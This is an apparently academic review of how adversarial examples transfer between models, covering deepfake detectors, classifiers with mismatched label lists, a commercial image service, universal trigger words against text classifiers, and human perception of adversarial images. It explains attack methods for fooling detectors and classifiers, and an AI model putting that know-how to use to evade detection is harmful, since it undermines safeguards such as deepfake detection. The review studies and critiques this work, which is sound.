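With two classes, there is only one wrong label, so two models that both err on the same input always agree. The same-mistake share is therefore 100% for every pair of models and every attack, and the same-mistake ratio equals the fooled rate. Uniform chance agreement, 1/(K − 1), is also 100%, so Cohen's kappa becomes zero divided by zero.

Two classes also hide the difference between erasure and added features, because evidence against "fake" is evidence for "authentic".

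*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* measures what the two models have in common instead. The researchers trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of faked training images. For each detector, they perturbed 2,000 faked images to make it label them authentic, then tested the perturbed images on the other 59. They used two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT. AutoAttack normally includes a loss that needs at least three class scores, so they had to leave that part out. CW-EOT looks for perturbations that still work after small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale.

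To isolate one factor, the researchers compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that didn't, while holding the other factors fixed. Sharing a factor raised the success rate by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Factor shared by surrogate and target model | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Set of faked training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
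| Architecture family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

If models share class features because they learned from the same data, the third row matters most, and its results depend heavily on the attack. The researchers suggest that the two attacks exploit different kinds of similarity between detectors, but they did not measure gradients or internal features. They also trained each combination only once, so they could not estimate how much of the variation comes from randomness in training.

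Even the 19-point effect is weaker evidence for class features than a match on a randomly chosen label among ten, because every attack aimed to change "fake" to "authentic". If detectors trained on the same images also share a tendency to label damaged images authentic, that would raise the success rate without any transfer of features. Attacks in the opposite direction, together with noise of equal size, would test for this.

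Average success rates were low, at 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. The rate rose to 96.4% when the researchers counted an image as a success if either attack, run on any other detector, produced a working perturbation. It was still 64.5% after they excluded surrogates that had the target's backbone or its complete set of faked training images. That stricter count still allows 60 to 80 attempts per image, so it measures a detector's exposure to a persistent attacker and is weak evidence about what any one pair of models shares.

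To get label-level evidence about detectors, an analyst could give them more labels. The faked images in this study came from four families: face swapping, face reenactment, whole-face synthesis and face editing. A model trained to name the family would have five labels, including "authentic", so each image would have four possible wrong labels. The relabel-and-train test also works with two classes, because it measures accuracy on ordinary pictures.

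### Label lists with nothing in common

If the surrogate has no class called "snake", it can't make the same mistake as a target model that answers "snake". Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer ...?*, got around this with a class correspondence matrix. They ran clean pictures from each of the surrogate's classes through the target model and recorded its answers. In symbols, the entry for surrogate class a and target label b is

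M(a, b) = fraction of clean pictures of class a that the target model labels b

The target model must output one of its own labels, so it classifies many lizards as "snake". To make it classify another image as "snake", the attacker uses the surrogate to perturb that image toward "lizard", as a proxy for "snake".

For the main tests, the researchers built 30 broad classes, each combining five ImageNet classes, and assigned 15 to the surrogates and the other 15 to the target models. They computed each perturbation on two surrogates together, with the usual limit of 16/255, and averaged the results over six target models. The table shows five of the pairs from the easier split, under an attack on the surrogate's internal features. The last column is the fourth divided by the third.

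| Proxy class on the surrogate | Intended label on the target | Target model wrong | Target gives intended label | Intended label as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vehicle | Large vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% | 86% |
| Boat | Large vehicle | 59.9% | 2.1% | 4% |
| Lizard | Snake | 69.8% | 56.5% | 81% |
| Insect | Beetle | 68.0% | 32.0% | 47% |
| Spider | Beetle | 45.9% | 5.7% | 12% |

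If errors were spread evenly over the 14 wrong labels, 7% of them would have the intended label. The first two rows are comparable because they have the same intended label and the same target models. If those models defaulted to "large vehicle" whenever something disturbed a picture, perturbations toward "boat" would also produce that label, but they almost never did. So the patterns that the surrogates associate with small vehicles must specifically affect the "large vehicle" score.

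Resemblance between the starting picture and the intended class doesn't explain the hits either. The success rate did vary with the class of the starting picture, from 32% for clothing to 84% for monkeys when the intended label was "snake". But for "beetle", the success rate was highest, at 51%, for pictures of terriers, which look nothing like beetles.

Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the hits to features that the two sets of classes share, such as the scaly skin of lizards and snakes or the thin jointed legs of beetles and spiders. If that is right, a class-specific feature doesn't depend on the name of the class. One model learns a texture as a sign of "lizard" and the other learns it as a sign of "snake", so a perturbation that adds the texture pushes each model toward its own label. In a second split, where the two lists had less in common, the best pair reached only 44.8%, which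 also fits this account.

The matrix is an imperfect guide, though. All five pairs in the table had strong correspondence on clean pictures, but two of them failed. A clean picture of a boat includes its size and outline, while a small perturbation may carry only faint textures, so the target model could confuse the clean classes because of features that no small perturbation can reproduce. The researchers also propose that strong correspondence is necessary for success, but they did not test this, since they attacked only pairs with strong correspondence. Weakly related pairs would have made a good control.

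They then tried the method on a larger scale, using ImageNet surrogates, target models trained on Places365 (a dataset of 365 kinds of scene), and twenty pairs of classes. For the eight pairs that both datasets include, such as "carousel", the target models gave the intended label 44% of the time on average. For the other twelve, the average was 26%, ranging from 6.6% ("geyser" as the proxy for "hot spring") to 59.5% ("mountain tent" for "campsite"). Even 6.6% is far above the 0.3% expected if predictions were spread evenly across the 365 classes.

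An analyst can use the matrix to count matches by pairing each surrogate label with the target label it most often corresponds to. The analyst should choose these pairs using only clean pictures, before anyone looks at the adversarial results. Several surrogate labels may share one target label, as "small vehicle" and "boat" would both be paired with "large vehicle". This raises chance agreement, so the baseline must also use the paired labels.

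### Label lists that overlap in part

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, varied how many classes, and how many training pictures of those classes, two models had in common. Each model learned half of a dataset's classes, and the total amount of training data stayed the same. The researchers ran untargeted attacks and measured how far the target model's accuracy fell on the shared classes. One would expect every correlation between overlap and success to be positive:

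| Dataset | Correlation of success with shared classes | Correlation of success with shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |

The researchers have no explanation for the negative values. Results varied most between runs when the models shared few classes. This is partly expected, because the test pictures came only from the shared classes, and a result based on two classes depends a lot on which two they are. The perturbation limit was also large, at 0.3. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that is nearly five times the usual 16/255 and could easily cause general damage.

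At each step, Richards and colleagues' modified attack hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes and averages the resulting perturbations over 100 such selections. Unlike an ordinary untargeted attack, it therefore can't rely on pushing the picture toward one easy wrong class. With this attack, the number of shared classes hardly affected success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, likely because the attack doesn't depend on a particular wrong class that the target model may not have. The researchers recorded only accuracy, so they did not check whether the target's wrong labels changed as this explanation predicts.

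Partial overlap also caps the same-mistake share. In an invented example, two models with 50 classes each have 25 in common, and both err on 400 pictures. On 220 of these, the surrogate's wrong label doesn't exist in the target model, so a match is impossible. If the models match on 90 of the other 180, the share is 22.5% of all joint errors but 50% of those where a match could occur. The second figure measures agreement better, and the correspondence rule can handle the 220 pictures it leaves out.

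### A commercial classifier with unknown labels

Liu and colleagues tested Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, without access to its training data or full list of labels. They submitted the targeted adversarial examples from their ImageNet experiments, 100 computed on VGG-16 alone and 100 on an ensemble of four networks. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true class for 57% of the VGG-16 examples and 76% of the ensemble examples. It gave labels close to the intended one for 2% and 18%, respectively.

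With 100 pictures in each group, the 95% intervals for the last two figures are about 1% to 7% and 12% to 27%, so the ensemble's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. Errors rose by a third and hits rose ninefold. The pattern was similar in the ImageNet tests, where the ensemble perturbations were also larger.

The rates are hard to interpret because they rest on the researchers' own judgement of which labels were close. Clarifai returns several labels per picture, which gives each picture several chances to match. For a pug perturbed toward "sea lion", its labels included "sea seal", "ocean" and "cute". A rose hip perturbed toward "stupa", a Buddhist monument, was labelled "Buddha" and "temple", which is persuasive. A viaduct perturbed toward "window screen" was labelled "window" and "wall", but "wall" might suit a viaduct anyway. As a simple control, the researchers could have shuffled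 the intended labels among the pictures and asked judges which pairs were close, without telling them which pairs were real. The share of shuffled pairs they called close would be the chance level.

### Trigger words in text classifiers

Text suits this kind of analysis well because an analyst can read the perturbation. A universal trigger is a word or short phrase that an attacker puts in front of every input to push a classifier toward one label. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) describes a search for triggers that starts with a neutral word such as "the" and uses the gradient to estimate which replacement would most reduce the loss on the intended label.

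Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, applied triggers to models trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The people who wrote the hypotheses left statistical traces, known as artefacts, because some words turn up mostly under one label. Pointwise mutual information measures this for a word w and a label l:

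PMI(w, l) = log [ P(w, l) / (P(w) · P(l)) ]

If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but 80% of hypotheses containing a certain word are contradictions, the ratio inside the brackets is 2.4. A word with no connection to the label has a ratio of 1, so its PMI is zero.

The triggers for each label tended to be words with high PMI for that label. High-PMI words also worked as triggers, and finding them required no surrogate model. When Wallace and colleagues put the words with the highest PMI for "contradiction" in front of entailed hypotheses, one model's accuracy on those pairs fell to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022), words picked in a similar way from the training data of a contract-clause classifier also worked as triggers, though less well than optimised ones.

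This is very direct evidence that perturbations exploit class features. The word predicts a label in the training data, an attacker can easily add it, and adding it pushes the model toward that label. Any model trained on the same data could have learned the same link, so two such models should make the same mistake.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, accuracy on entailment pairs would also fall if the model answered "neutral", so a full test needs to report how often each wrong label appears. Three classes leave two wrong labels, so the chance level for each is 50%. Second, almost any word may lower accuracy about as much as an optimised one. In one comparison in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), accuracy on SNLI fell from 91.0% to 0.1% with the optimised trigger "mars" and to 0.6% with "sisters", a word from the random baseline. In another, it fell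 from 79.5% to 66.1% with an optimised word and to 66.7% with a random one.

One reason could be that an added word can change the correct answer. "A man is outside" follows from "A man is walking his dog in the park", but it's less clear that "sisters a man is outside" does, and adding "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning. A small perturbation of a photograph doesn't change its true class, but in text the analyst has to check that the correct answer is still the same, ideally with human readers. The random-word control then shows how much of the effect is due to the particular word.

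### Free-form answers

A language model asked to pick a label from a list may give an answer that isn't on it. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has to choose among "sadness", "joy", "love", "anger", "fear" and "surprise" and answers "happy". An exact string comparison would count "happy" and "joy" as different mistakes, so someone has to map the answers to labels before counting.

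The mapping can make different mistakes count as the same one. Suppose the true label is "joy" and both models err. If they chose independently and uniformly among the other five original labels, they would match 20% of the time. If an analyst merges the six labels into "positive" and "negative", only a negative answer counts as wrong, so every joint error is a match, as with binary detectors. A catch-all group has a similar effect, because "I can't tell" and "blue" would both go into "other" and count as the same mistake.

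Automatic grouping can do this less visibly. Wang, Liang and colleagues turn each text and the model's answer into two lists of numbers, join the lists, and sort the results into groups with a clustering program. This suits their purpose of training a surrogate. If an analyst used the method to compare two models, the models' joined lists for a given text would share half their numbers, so both answers could land in the same group because the text is the same.

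Some classifiers assign several labels at once, which inflates agreement further. If two models each assign three of the six emotions at random, they share at least one 95% of the time, compared with 17% if each assigns one. To keep these effects out of the result, the analyst should fix the mapping in advance, map each answer without seeing the text or the other model's answer, and compute chance agreement from the mapped labels.

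Models that take both pictures and text raise the same issue. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) include one experiment with a clear label-level measure, which counts a transfer as successful only if another network gives the chosen wrong class. They trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed, then computed one perturbation for 20 pictures of a single class. Perturbations added to the picture worked about as well on the other networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Perturbations added to a network's internal numbers seldom transferred.

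Their explanation is that two networks can compute the same function from differently arranged internal numbers. If the second network's arrangement is a random rotation of the first's, an internal perturbation keeps on average only about √(2/(πH)) of its strength, where H is the number of internal numbers, or 3.5% for H = 512. So a failed transfer of this kind is not evidence that two networks lack common features. For vision-language models, Gupta and colleagues had another model score the generated text. Those scores don't show whether two models named the same wrong object. Testing that would require a question with a fixed list of answers.

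### People as the target model

If people also tended to choose the machine's wrong label, the perturbation would have to contain a resemblance to the class that isn't specific to one network. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people images that had fooled a network and asked them to guess the label the network had given. Most of their tests used synthetic patterns, which have no true class, but they also tried altered digits and photographs with a small noisy patch.

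They mainly reported the share of participants who beat chance, which was 88% in a test with 48 images and 48 possible labels. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure makes weak agreement look strong. Chance is one match in 48, so anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with the machine, as did half of those with exactly one. About 45% of participants guessing at random would count as agreeing under that rule. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the average agreement and ran new tests. The last column below corrects for uniform chance in the same way as kappa.

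| Images | Other labels on offer | Chance | People chose the machine's label | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 synthetic patterns | One at random | 50% | 74.2% | 0.48 |
| Same 48 | The machine's second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Same 48 | The other 47 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 0.08 |
| Altered digits | The other digits, except the original | 11.1% | 16.0% | 0.06 |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | One at random | 50% | 73.5% | 0.47 |
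| 10 of the synthetic patterns | Three at random | 25% | 49.8% | 0.33 |
| Same 10 | Three that share visible features with the image | 25% | 28.5% | 0.05 |

The last two rows use identical images, and the result depends almost entirely on which alternative labels people are offered. One image was a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" with over 99% confidence, choosing from 1,000 labels. People can easily rule out a random label such as "baseball", but "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" fit the curve as well as "volcano" does. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people make educated guesses from colour and shape.

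Their stricter test may instead understate how much people agree with the networks. In a later experiment they used 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People chose that label less often than chance when the alternatives were competitive. But the researchers had picked those alternatives by asking other people what each image looked like, and offering such popular answers will tend to push the machine's label below the 25% expected by chance. The experiment shows that people would rarely make the networks' mistake unprompted, even where the networks agree with one another, but it can't rule out that the image contains some weaker evidence for the machine's label.

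Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, looked for that weaker evidence in ordinary photographs with small perturbations. In their first experiment, people saw a picture briefly and chose between its true class and the attack's target class. Their error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with a control, the same perturbation turned upside down. The researchers point out that this doesn't show that the perturbation drew people toward the target class, since they may just have found the true class harder to see. With only two options, every error is a choice of the target class, as with a binary detector.

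A later experiment solves this problem. The researchers made two versions of one photograph, each perturbed toward a different wrong class, such as "sheep" and "chair". They showed people both versions side by side with no time limit and asked which looked more like a sheep or, in other blocks of trials, more like a chair. Neither answer was the true class, so damage to the original object could not explain why people would choose one version for sheep and the other for chair. People's choices matched the networks' 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance, with pixel changes of 2 to 16 on a 0-to-255 scale.

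That is good evidence that the perturbations carry some class-specific information that people can use. The effect is small, and participants could show it without mistaking the photograph for a sheep or a chair. Veerabadran and colleagues also found that people were more sensitive to some classes than others, so an average over classes could hide which ones produce the effect.
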